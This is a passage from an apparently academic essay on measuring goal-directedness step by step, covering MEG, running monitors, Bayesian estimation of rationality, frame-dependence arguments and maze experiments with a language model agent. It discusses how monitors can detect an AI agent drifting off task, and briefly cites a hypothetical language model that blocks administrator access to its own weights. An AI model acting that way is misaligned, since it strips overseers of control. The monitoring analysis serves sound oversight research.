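Scoring each step would distinguish an assistant that wanders off task for ten steps from one that makes a single typing error, even when their whole-run scores are the same. The first assistant's score would dip for ten steps and the second's for only one.

Averages hide other patterns too. Suppose three systems each average 0.5 over a hundred steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. One works at half strength throughout, another works at full strength for fifty steps and then stops, and the third alternates between bursts of effort and idleness. The average predicts step 101 well only for the first system. A short burst can also matter while barely raising the average. A system that does nothing for 990 steps and then carries out a ten-step plan perfectly has completed the plan with an average of only 0.01.

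The most practical argument concerns monitors, the people or programs that watch a run and can stop it. A monitor needs a score before the run ends, and a running average reacts more slowly the longer the system has stayed on task. Suppose the monitor intervenes when the share of on-task steps falls below 0.9. If a system abandons its task after 30 good steps, the monitor intervenes 4 steps later. After 300 good steps the delay is 34 steps, and after 3,000 it is 334.

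### Which measures split into steps

MEG, which scores how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy, is already a sum over decisions. Each step contributes

$$m_t=\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\frac{1}{A}.$$

For the mouse that walks to the cheese four times in five, the best-fitting model also assigns the cheese a probability of 0.8. A trip towards the cheese scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47. A trip away scores −0.92, because a single step can score below zero even though a whole policy can't. The mouse's MEG is the average of these two scores, weighted by how often each trip happens, which is 0.19.

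The model policy π_β takes future rewards into account, so a good move gets its score when the system makes it, even if the reward comes fifty steps later. This suits monitoring, but using one β for the whole episode is less convenient, because the score of step 3 then depends partly on what the system does at step 90.

The log odds between "agent" and "device" also split, since each description predicts the actions one at a time:

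$$\ln\frac{M_g(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}{M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}=\sum_t \ln\frac{M_g(y_t\mid\text{past})}{M_d(y_t\mid\text{past})}.$$

These increments partly reflect what the observer has learned. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese ten times in a row, cheese is the only candidate goal, and the observer doesn't know the mouse's error rate at the start. As the observer learns that the mouse rarely errs, the probability that the agent description gives each move rises from 1/2 for the first to 2/3 for the second and 10/11 for the tenth. If the alternative is a device that always guesses evenly, the first move adds nothing to the log odds, while the identical tenth move adds 0.60.

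The layout of the surroundings also affects how certain an observer can be about the goal. Orseau and colleagues plotted the probability of each goal along the path where the triangle changed its target balloon. Between steps 3 and 19, the observer could tell that the triangle was not heading for the magenta balloon, but not which of the others was its target. Once the triangle turned away from the blue balloon, the observer became sure of the green one only after the entrance to the middle corridor. An uncertain stretch in such a plot may mean only that several goals lie in the same direction.

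The remaining measures can't be split into steps without a new definition. GD, the share of attainable performance that a system achieves, is a ratio of totals. Suppose random play earns nothing, and a system earns the 1 point available at its first step but none of the 9 available at its second. Its GD is 0.1, while the average of its stepwise ratios is 0.5. A stepwise version would also require the experimenter to work out what the system could still have achieved after each step.

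Error-incoherence compares repeated runs, so it is undefined for a single step of one run. An experimenter could compare step 40 across many runs, but the model may be testing code at step 40 in one run and still writing it in another. Kosoy's *g* compares the complexity of an entire policy with that of its goal and beliefs, and the shortest program for a policy doesn't divide into steps. An experimenter could in principle reapply *g* to the rest of the policy after each step, but that would be a different measure.

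### Twenty choices

In an invented example, a mouse makes 20 choices between going towards some cheese and going away from it. The cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1 every time, and no choice affects a later one. The mouse goes towards the cheese for the first ten choices, then alternates for the last ten, starting with a move away.

With one β for the whole episode, the model fits 15 moves towards the cheese out of 20 by assigning such moves a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a β of about 0.55. Each move towards the cheese scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, and each move away scores −0.69. With a separate β for each half, the model predicts the first ten moves perfectly and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the last ten.

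| | One β | One β per half |
|---|---|---|
| First ten choices | 4.05 | 6.93 |
| Last ten choices | −1.44 | 0 |
| All twenty | 2.62 | 6.93 |

The scores are in nats, and each figure is rounded separately. Even with a single β, the per-step scores show that the mouse's behaviour changed. But they understate how consistent the mouse was at first and make its random behaviour look worse than random.

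The second model fits better by 4.32 nats, but that alone is weak evidence for it, because an extra parameter can never make the fit worse. A fair comparison must penalise the extra freedom. The change could have come at any of the 19 points between choices, and specifying one of them adds a penalty of ln 19, or 2.94 nats. The extra β adds half of ln 20, or 1.50 nats, under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for added parameters. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses the same criterion to decide how many intentions to attribute to laboratory mice. The total penalty is about 4.44 nats, slightly more than the gain, so an observer should keep the single β, although the mouse's behaviour looks as if it changed halfway.

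A small change in the record would reverse that verdict. If the alternation had started with a move towards the cheese, the first 11 choices would all have been successes. The best place for the change would be one step later, and the gain would be 5.06, enough to justify the second β. With more data, the second β is clearly justified. If the pattern doubles in length, with 20 successes followed by ten moves each way, the gain is 8.63 and the penalty only 5.51. This is because the gain grows in proportion to the length of the record, while the penalty grows with its logarithm.

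A short lapse in the middle of a run is harder to establish, because an observer has to locate both its beginning and its end. Suppose the assistant makes ninety two-way choices and stays on task except during one lapse, when it alternates between on-task and off-task moves. Allowing a separate β for the lapse carries a penalty of about 10.5 nats. For a ten-step lapse, the separate β improves the fit by 13.1 nats, which exceeds the penalty. For a six-step lapse, the improvement is only 9.8 nats, so this test couldn't distinguish the lapse from scattered mistakes.

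### The price of a finer scale

Even if two values of β are better than one, fitting a new β at every step gives a useless result. The best-fitting β is infinite after a single move towards the cheese and minus infinity after a move away. Either way, the model predicts the move perfectly and the step gets the maximum score of ln 2. A mouse that tosses a coin for all twenty choices would then score 13.86 nats, the same as a mouse that always moves towards the cheese.

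The problem appears even in longer windows, which are stretches of consecutive steps that share one β. The table shows the average total over 20 choices for a coin-tossing mouse, whose true MEG is 0.

| Choices per window | Number of windows | Average total in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 20 | 13.86 |

Each window adds roughly half a nat or more of spurious goal-directedness, so using four times as many windows at least quadruples the spurious total. Ruling out negative values of β halves every figure in the last column, but the total still grows with the number of windows.

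MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over recorded episodes gives an unbiased estimate of MEG, which is true for a fixed β. The first row also shows that choosing the best β from the same recordings pushes the estimate up. This excess disappears as the number of episodes grows.

Repeated episodes can allow finer resolution if the changes come at the same point each time. With 500 recordings of the mouse, an observer could estimate β separately for step 11 from 500 choices. But if the mouse loses interest at a different moment in each recording, the average shows a gradual decline that happened in none of them. The observer then has to rely on neighbouring steps within each recording. A single odd action could be noise or a real change of intention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) makes the general point that reliably telling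 the two apart takes information about when the actions happened.

### Estimating β while someone walks

Robots that share space with people already estimate β during a run and act on the result. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, flew a small quadcopter through a room in which a person was walking. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known place and keeps a probability *b* for each of about ten values of β. Whenever the person moves, it multiplies each probability by how well that β predicted the movement, then rescales them to add up to 1:

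$$b_{t+1}(\beta)=\frac{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\,b_t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}\pi_{\beta'}(a_t\mid s_t)\,b_t(\beta')}.$$

If the person walks straight to the expected place, high values of β become more probable and the robot predicts a narrow path. If the person swerves, low values become more probable, the predicted positions spread out, and the robot keeps further away. Between observations, the robot also evens out the probabilities a little, which makes older movements count for less.

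How quickly the robot forgets strongly affects how soon it detects a change. Suppose that, for the twenty choices, the robot considers only two values of β, one corresponding to going towards the cheese 95 per cent of the time and the other to tossing a coin, and starts with equal confidence in both. Without forgetting, the ten early successes count so strongly against coin-tossing that it becomes the more probable hypothesis only at choice 17, after the fourth miss. If 5 per cent of the probability of each value passes to the other between choices, this happens at choice 11, after the first miss. But the robot would then also switch to the coin-tossing hypothesis if a steady mouse slipped once. No setting gives both a quick response and few false alarms, so the right one depends on whether a slow response or a false alarm would be worse.

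Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the robot's confidence in its own model, not as the person's rationality. One of their examples shows why. Someone walking to a known place swerves around spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about. The estimated β falls, though the person is pursuing the same goal as purposefully as before. The interpretation hardly matters for safe flight, because the robot should be careful whether the person has become less rational or the model is wrong. But it matters a great deal for measuring goal-directedness, because a falling score may indicate a lapse, an unmodelled obstacle or a different goal.

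One way to tell these apart is to estimate the goal along with β. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this for several people at once. Its running example is a shopper who may be heading for any of several items, or may stop suddenly to check a phone. The robot updates its predictions 125 times a second, which is fast enough when the goals are places on a map, but it still needs a list of candidate places.

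*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) learns the candidate goals from the recordings. At each step, a small neural network with a memory of the episode gives every goal a weight, and the model multiplies this weight by the probability of the observed action under that goal. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.8 if a mouse wants water and 0.2 if it is going home. With equal weights, the probability of "water" is 0.8. If the earlier part of the episode gives "home" a weight of 0.9, the probability of "water" drops to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

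Sheng and colleagues checked the method on a simulated traveller whose true goal they knew. Each barrier the traveller met raised its chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90 per cent. The estimated goal followed this hidden count of barriers and switched sharply after repeated ones. The model can also penalise rapid switching, and they used those penalties for recordings of real mice but not in the simulation, so how long an intention appears to last depends partly on the analyst's choices. The method estimates which goal is active at each step but doesn't measure how strongly the system pursues it.

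### Steps with nothing at stake

A per-step score also depends on the situation. When every action is equally good, the soft-optimal policy gives each of them a probability of 1/*A* whatever β is, so

$$m_t=\ln\frac{1}{A}-\ln\frac{1}{A}=0.$$

An assistant waiting for tests to finish may have only equally good options, in which case it scores zero for that step, however determined it is to finish the task. Low stakes also reduce the score. For the mouse with a β of 0.55, going towards the cheese scores 0.41 when reaching it is worth 2 points more than missing it, but only 0.05 when the difference is 0.2 points.

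A dip in the scores can therefore mark an easy stretch of the task instead of a lapse, and a monitor that raises an alarm at every dip will interrupt systems that are only waiting. Plotting the estimated β works better, because when all values of β predict a step equally well, the updating rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. The estimate then stays the same until the system faces a choice that matters. With forgetting, the estimate slowly becomes less certain, which is reasonable because the observer has learned nothing new about the system.

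### Whether the system foresees its own change

A changing β creates a further problem for tasks in which early choices affect later ones. Estimating how good an action is now requires an assumption about how well the system will choose later. MEG uses the same β for every future step. If β can change, the observer has to decide whether the system expects the change.

Suppose a mouse can take a safe path worth 2 points or climb onto a ledge, where it faces a second choice worth +10 for a right step and −10 for a wrong one. The mouse chooses carefully at first but will choose at random on the ledge. If it doesn't foresee this, it values the ledge at 10 and climbs. If it does foresee it, it values the ledge at 0 and takes the safe path. An observer who assumes the mouse has no foresight will give the safe path a heavily negative score, while one who assumes foresight will score it as the right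 choice.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) calls a planner naive if it assumes its future self will value things as it does now, and sophisticated if it predicts its future choices correctly. The distinction comes from research on people whose preferences shift as a reward gets closer. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) gives everyday examples of both. People act naively when they repeatedly put off a task because they believe they will get to it soon, and act with sophistication when they lock themselves into savings plans that are costly to change.

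Most of the methods above treat the system as naive. The model of Sheng and colleagues plans for each goal as if it were permanent, and Lu and colleagues hold the current estimates of β and the goal fixed when they predict a person's path. This assumption is harmless for walking across a room, but it would be a poor one for an AI agent that writes itself notes because it expects to lose track of its task later. Writing the notes takes time away from the task, so a naive model would treat it as a mistake.

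### The sleeping doctor

A doctor who falls asleep still wants to cure her patients. On a dispositional view, having a goal means that one would pursue it in suitable circumstances, even if those circumstances are absent for hours, just as a glass is fragile even while it stands safely on a shelf. On this view, only the exercise of goal-directedness varies from step to step, and a system that keeps one policy throughout a run can't become more or less goal-directed during it.

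*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), which offers a theory of when AI assistants should act unprompted, supports part of this view. In this theory, a standing intention can stay dormant, become active or be put off, and doing nothing may be the best way to serve it. In Ferreira's example, an assistant receives an urgent alarm from a system at its user's workplace, several messages from relatives about something at school, and a reminder that the user has been sitting still too long, all at almost the same time. It should raise the alarm at once and leave the rest for later. Ferreira treats agency as a matter of degree, but he analyses whole behavioural episodes, including any waiting. A monitor that counted each quiet step as a lapse would misjudge such an assistant. MEG can handle the case if waiting is one of the available actions and the utility function rewards good timing,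 because waiting is then the best choice.

The sleeping doctor is a harder case, since she isn't choosing to wait. But her case shows only that she can keep a goal while not acting on it, which doesn't mean her dispositions stay constant. Rubber is brittle when very cold and flexible when warm, though the same physical laws cover both states. Likewise, a whispered request for help brings the doctor running when she is awake but may do nothing when she is asleep, so her dispositions have temporarily changed. A policy stays the same throughout a run only because it is defined over every possible history. Knowing that it stays the same doesn't tell us how the system would respond now, given its actual history.

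An experimenter can often test whether an AI agent's dispositions have changed or only its opportunities. Suppose the assistant is looking at photographs at step 65. The experimenter copies the run at that point, gives the copy a small coding problem, and compares its response with that of a copy made at step 20. If the earlier copy works on the problem and the later one ignores it, the assistant's dispositions have changed.

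The dispositional view is right that scores based only on behaviour measure how far a system is acting on a goal, rather than whether it has one. For monitoring, how far it is acting on the goal is often what matters. A driver who falls asleep still wants to get home, but the car leaves the road. These scores are not enough when the concern is a goal that the system has had no opportunity to pursue. Such a goal can score zero at every step of a long run and still guide the system's behaviour as soon as an opportunity comes.

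### A moving causal boundary

Some researchers include variation over time in their definition of agency. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia proposed that an agent is something that repeatedly opens and closes its causal links with its surroundings. Their model has three units, each either on or off: a sensor *S*, a motor *M* and an environment *E*. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor and the motor affects the environment. The motor also affects the sensor directly, which lets the agent alter its own input.

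They take a quantity called Φ from integrated information theory, a theory originally about consciousness. Φ measures how much the causal relations within a group of parts would change if one cut the group in two where the cut does least damage. At each step, they compare Φ for the sensor and motor with Φ for all three units:

$$\Delta\Phi=\Phi_{SM}-\Phi_{SME}.$$

If the difference is positive, the most integrated unit is the agent alone. If it is negative, the causal boundary takes in the environment too. The measure of agency for a run is

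$$\mathcal{A}=\langle|\Delta\Phi|\rangle-|\langle\Delta\Phi\rangle|,$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages over time. If ΔΦ is +0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, the first term is 0.1, the second is 0 and the result is 0.1. If ΔΦ alternates between +0.3 and +0.1, both terms are 0.2 and the result is 0. The score is therefore zero whenever the boundary stays in one place.

The boundary always enclosed all three units when the link from motor to sensor was weak, and it enclosed only the agent when the link was strong. It varied during a run only when the link's strength was in a narrow range in between. The model's rules stay fixed during a run, so the example shows how a property of a system can vary from moment to moment even when its rules don't.

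The formula contains no goal, however, so it doesn't measure goal-directedness. Aguilera and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce agents that tried to stay in the lit one of two squares, and varied how strongly the agents were coupled to their environment. The best agents did better as the coupling grew stronger, but at most strengths the majority of the top 20 had an agency score of zero. Most scored above zero only near a coupling of 1, where the researchers suggest the task had become possible but was not yet trivial. An agent can therefore score zero even if it successfully pursues the light by simple reaction. Although ΔΦ has a value at every step, the agency score is again a single number for the whole run.

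### Degrees without a single scale

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) offer a graded theory but reject a single score. The "time" of the title refers mainly to the different speeds at which the parts of a living thing act, decay and get replaced. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction on one timescale, and the cell has to replace it on another. López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a diagram of a self-maintaining system that can sense and respond, then delete relations from it one by one. One diagram ranks at or below another if the other contains all of its relations.

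This gives a partial order, since two diagrams may each contain something the other lacks. López-Díaz and Gershenson split one of their diagrams into a part that has a kind of memory but doesn't maintain itself, and a part that is a minimal self-maintaining loop. Neither part ranks above the other. If they are right, an observer would need several curves to show how agency changes during a run, and two moments might not be comparable.

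One of the curves López-Díaz and Gershenson propose, the Anticipatory Modulation Index, has a value at each moment. It compares two predictions of a system's next action. The first uses what the system senses, its surroundings, its history and how close it is to breaking down. The second adds internal variables that may represent its future prospects. The index is the amount by which adding these variables reduces the prediction error. For a slime mould, which has no nervous system, a biologist could test whether adding its internal oscillations to data on the surrounding chemicals improves predictions of its next movement. Because the oscillations might be a mere by-product, López-Díaz and Gershenson also require that disrupting them make the organism worse at looking after itself, by more than general damage of the same size would.

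The theory is conceptual so far, with expected results for slime moulds, synthetic vesicles and small "xenobots" built from living cells, but no measurements. Its standard for goal-directedness is also much stricter than MEG's. López-Díaz and Gershenson count a system as goal-directed only if it tends to preserve its own organisation, and they exclude goals that a designer or user has assigned. By that standard, a coding assistant has no goal-directedness at any step, even if its scores vary.

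## The case that there is no objective quantity to measure

López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that a coding assistant has any goal-directedness, while MEG can give the same assistant a high score. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard doubt that any fact could settle this disagreement. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They mainly criticize MEG, testing it with four variations on its own example of a mouse that may or may not want cheese.

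### Variations on the mouse

In the simplest variation, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a definition based on optimal behaviour would count aimless wandering as perfect pursuit. MEG avoids this because it gives 0 whenever a system can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because 0 nats always means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance, not that the mouse has no goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner and a well-fed one that wanders about both score 0 for cheese. To tell them apart, we need to measure goal-directedness towards something else, such as the number of corners visited.

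Replacing the mouse with a stone said to crave cheese changes little. A stone has only one option, so its maximum score is ln 1, which is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case. But the result depends on which options the modeller lists. If the stone is lying on the cheese and the list also includes "left" and "right", it gets the maximum score, like the rock that happened to seal a bottle.

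Next, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think MEG's answer depends on what "affecting the utility" means. They have a point about the wording of the zero-influence result, which applies only if the mouse's choice influences nothing the utility depends on. The choice does influence which side the mouse falls in from. But the proof by MacDermott and colleagues needs only that every policy has the same expected utility, so it covers the black hole too. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for ending up in the hole. If the modeller instead makes the side of entry the target, the same mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69, for falling in from the left. The case shows that someone has to choose the target, but it doesn't show that the measure fails.

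Rajcic and Søgaard separately raise a more serious problem, which is how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece, and does it want it now or later? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win by a certain margin? If the maze has only ever contained cheddar, "wants cheddar" and "wants cheese" fit the record equally well and get the same score. But several of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions, such as whether the mouse would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, could be tested by experiment. Suppose an experimenter sets out a dish of cheddar, a dish of brie and an empty dish. The table gives the MEG of three mice, in nats per choice.

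| What the mouse takes | Score for any cheese | Score for cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheddar | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Cheddar and brie equally often | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Cheddar 7 times in 10, otherwise the empty dish | 0.003 | 0.28 |

The cheddar score separates the mouse that insists on cheddar from the one that eats either cheese, although their scores for cheese in general are the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under the strong assumptions that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly, and that the experimenter can observe everything and design new environments at will. Even then there is always another distinction to test, such as whether the mouse would settle for legal ownership of the cheddar. Rajcic and Søgaard also have in mind a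 language model that blocks administrator access to its own weights, and it would be much harder to state that goal precisely than to label three dishes. MEG can still give a score for a stated goal, but there is no single number for how much a system wants cheese until someone has said what counts as cheese and as getting it.

The last variation adds a second mouse. Both mice smell the cheese, each sees what the other decides, and they choose at the same moment. The arrows between their decisions form a loop, so MEG gives no score, because it is defined only for graphs without loops. This is the only case that falls outside the definition, but the loop comes partly from how the example is drawn, since neither mouse can see a choice the other hasn't made yet. If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, the arrows run forward in time and the loop disappears.

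Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculation becomes intractable, because finding how rational players would respond to each other takes exponentially more work as the number of decisions grows. MEG doesn't require that work if the modeller treats the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's surroundings, but the score then depends on the second mouse. Suppose there is cheese on both sides, but the mice fight and go hungry if they meet. A mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 if the other always goes right, and 0 if the other tosses a coin. If the other mouse keeps changing its policy in response, there are no fixed surroundings to score against, so the objection has force in that case.

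### Interpretation and measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue, more generally, that if the intentional stance justifies attributing a goal whenever doing so predicts behaviour well, several interpretations of one system can be equally valid. In their view, treating a measure based on that stance as tracking the system's real goal brings back the hidden inner goals that the stance was meant to avoid.

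Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system helps identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals have no unique signature in a network's weights, which is plausible, since many different arrangements of weights can perform the same task. But the result doesn't show that the networks' tasks were unmeasurable, because giving each network a few examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

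Critics who make this case concede that the measures can be useful tools if their users state the assumptions behind them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems and human override, treats stating the assumptions as an answer to the whole objection, because a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. But a result that depends on a chosen interpretation doesn't become objective because the choice is explicit.

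### One thermostat, four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that the observer makes beforehand. For them, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They think the observer has to make a choice to apply each of these conditions, as a thermostat set to 20° illustrates.

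An observer could draw the system's boundary around a thermostat's control box, which takes in a temperature and puts out a switching signal. The observer could also include the heater, which makes heat the output. If the boundary includes the room as well, the steady temperature becomes an internal state, and the system no longer steers anything outside itself.

Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the modeller includes in the causal model. If the model contains only the temperature, the switch and the heat, the action seems to start at the switch. If the modeller adds the person who set the dial, the switch seems more like something that carries out that person's decision. Abel and colleagues give the similar example of a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, where the action is better traced to the ball and its operator than to the wall.

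A broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" as well as a working one does. An observer can exclude the broken one by requiring that the goal be useful for prediction, but Abel and colleagues count that requirement as part of the frame.

Whether the thermostat is adaptive depends only on which changes count. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, since it responds to the temperature, but not if the rule itself has to change, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which also treats agency as a matter of degree, excludes thermostats because they can't adjust when their actions start to have different effects.

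This argument supports the claim that verdicts depend on the frame better than it supports the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive power might be a principled basis for it. Several of their claims are only that some systems, or nearly all of them, get different verdicts in different plausible frames. If every plausible frame gives the same verdict, as may well happen for a person, the dependence doesn't matter. They present the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

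### How far the comparison with velocity goes

Velocity depends on a frame of reference too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Velocity is still objective, because it has one correct value in any given frame. MEG is objective in the same way. If the goal is cheese, the options are left and right, and the mouse finds the cheese four times in five, its score is 0.19 nats, whoever does the calculation.

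In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is more than a way of seeing things. The pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example was ten rows of ninety dots, printed as five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. If noise has flipped a quarter of the 900 dots, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 730 bits and the rule for the bars adds a few more, which is still less than the 900 bits of the full list. If noise has flipped half of the dots, describing them as bars with exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot.

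More than one pattern can pass the test. Dennett imagined two people betting on the next dot, one with a simple rule that often fails and the other with a complicated rule that fails less often. Both can get rich. They are free to choose their rules, but they don't decide whether the bets pay off. Dennett contrasted this with Richard Rorty's view that such patterns exist only in the eyes of the beholders. Millhouse (2021) proposes a more strongly realist test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way. Such a test would count against frames with contrived variables.

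The comparison with velocity fails when observers use different frames, because no rule converts a score for cheese into a score for cheddar. To convert velocities from the ground's frame to the train's, an observer subtracts 30, and the same number works for every object on board. The mouse that always takes cheddar and the mouse that eats both cheeses each score 0.41 for cheese, but they score 1.10 and 0.06 for cheddar. The ranking can even reverse, since the mouse that eats both cheeses scores higher for cheese than the one that sometimes picks the empty dish, but lower for cheddar. An observer can work out both scores from a mouse's full policy, but can't work out one score from the other.

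The philosopher Donald Davidson likened rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejected the analogy because two interpretations can make different predictions about what someone will do next, do about equally well in the long run, and leave no deeper fact to decide between them. His defence of real patterns therefore supports the claim that a score is objective within a frame, but not that there is one correct frame.

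Entropy may be a better comparison than velocity. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) points out that a goal-directed process brings many starting states to the same end, as when a thermostat brings rooms at 10°, 15° and 17° all to about 20°. This reduces the entropy of the part of the world being described, but the underlying laws of physics are reversible, so the reduction depends on how the observer describes the system. The paper takes this as a sign of the observer's role in goal-directedness. But engineers measure entropy and design engines with it, even though the entropy under one description doesn't generally determine the entropy under another. Goal-directedness therefore isn't made subjective by the lack of a rule for converting scores between descriptions, but a score is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know which description it is based on.

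### The clock is part of the frame

An observer who scores behaviour from moment to moment also has to choose how long a step lasts and where an episode begins and ends. Suppose the goal is to keep the room as close to 20° as possible on average, and the thermostat turns the heater on at 19° and off at 21°. The room warms by 0.2° a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off, so the heater alternates between ten minutes on and ten minutes off.

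If an observer treats every minute as a separate episode with one step, the thermostat looks erratic. Seven minutes after the heater comes on, the room is at 20.4°. With the heater on, the room will be 0.5° from the target on average over the next minute, compared with 0.3° with the heater off, so the thermostat is taking the worse action. Over the full twenty minutes, it takes the better action ten times and the worse one eight times, and at exactly 20° the two actions tie. The best-fitting model therefore gives the better action a probability of 10/18, and the minute that starts at 20.4° scores

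$$\ln\frac{8}{18}-\ln\frac{1}{2}\approx-0.12.$$

Suppose the observer treats each ten-minute stretch as a single step. Starting at 19°, heating for ten minutes keeps the room 0.5° from the target on average, while not heating would leave it 2° away. The thermostat always makes the right choice, and the step containing the same moment scores ln 2, or +0.69.

Changing only the episode boundary also changes the result. If the observer groups ten one-minute steps into an episode, the model includes each action's effect on later minutes. Starting from 19°, choosing actions by coin toss would leave the room about 1° from the target on average, compared with 0.5° for the thermostat, so the thermostat now does clearly better than chance. The thermostat and the room behave identically in all three calculations.

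*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives a rule for converting a related quantity between step lengths. It concerns systems that learn how much long-term reward each action brings. In smoothly changing surroundings, halving an action's duration roughly halves the difference it makes to that reward, so the differences between actions vanish as the steps get shorter. Dividing them by the step length gives a quantity that stays meaningful. The rule doesn't carry over to MEG, because each decision between *A* actions can add as much as ln *A* to the score, so halving every step doubles the maximum for the same hour. Dividing by step length also couldn't turn the thermostat's −0.12 into +0.69.

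Dennett found that a poor choice of units can hide a pattern without removing it from the data. If someone cuts the 900 dots into groups of four and writes each group as one symbol, the bars become very hard to spot, because their width of ten dots doesn't line up with the groups. Ten-minute steps are better than separate one-minute episodes for predicting the thermostat, since they make every choice predictable. But an observer can choose them only after learning that the heater runs in ten-minute stretches. For an AI agent, a single word of output, a command and a whole subtask could each count as one step, and a monitor has to choose one before the run begins.

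## Does goal-directedness change within an episode?

Once an observer has fixed a goal and a step length, experiments can show whether a system's goal-directedness score changes during an episode. Language models, adults and babies all change their behaviour within a single episode, sometimes abruptly, but something other than weaker goal pursuit could explain almost all of this change.

Suppose an assistant stops coding and opens some photographs. It may still be aiming to finish the code, but less strongly, so it is easier to distract. It may have switched to a different goal, such as finding a good picture. Or it may be pursuing finished code as strongly as before, but its beliefs or the stakes have changed. For example, it may wrongly believe the photographs are part of the job, or it may have nothing else to do while the tests run.

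These explanations predict different mistakes. If the assistant is pursuing its goal more weakly, its mistakes should not favour any particular outcome. If it has switched goals, they should favour some other outcome. If it has a false belief, its actions should make sense given that belief, and correcting the belief should stop the mistakes at once.

### Move by move through a maze

Raghu Arghal and colleagues have come closest to measuring goal pursuit step by step, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some without walls and others full mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and made one move at a time. It attempted each grid ten times, and an attempt ended if it reached 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route.

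The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route. On average, 97.3 per cent of moves were correct in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest. Every move was correct in grids without walls, but only two thirds were in full mazes.

Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps, beyond which the data became noisy. But squares 20 steps from the goal exist mainly in large or winding grids, where the model does worse anyway. When Arghal and colleagues separated the effects of distance, grid size and how winding the grid was, distance mattered much only in the larger grids. The overall decline therefore doesn't by itself show that pursuit strengthens towards the end of an episode, when an agent is usually closer to the goal.

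An agent may pursue a goal with constant strength even when its accuracy rises during an episode. Suppose it values reaching the goal at 1, discounted by 10 per cent for each remaining step. Two steps away, a move towards the goal is worth 0.9 and a move away from it 0.73. Twenty steps away, the same moves are worth 0.135 and 0.109. If β, the rationality parameter, is 20 throughout, the agent picks the better move 97 per cent of the time when it is two steps away, but only 63 per cent of the time when it is twenty steps away. Its accuracy rises as it nears the goal because the difference in value between the two moves grows.

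### A useless key

In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key in place. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

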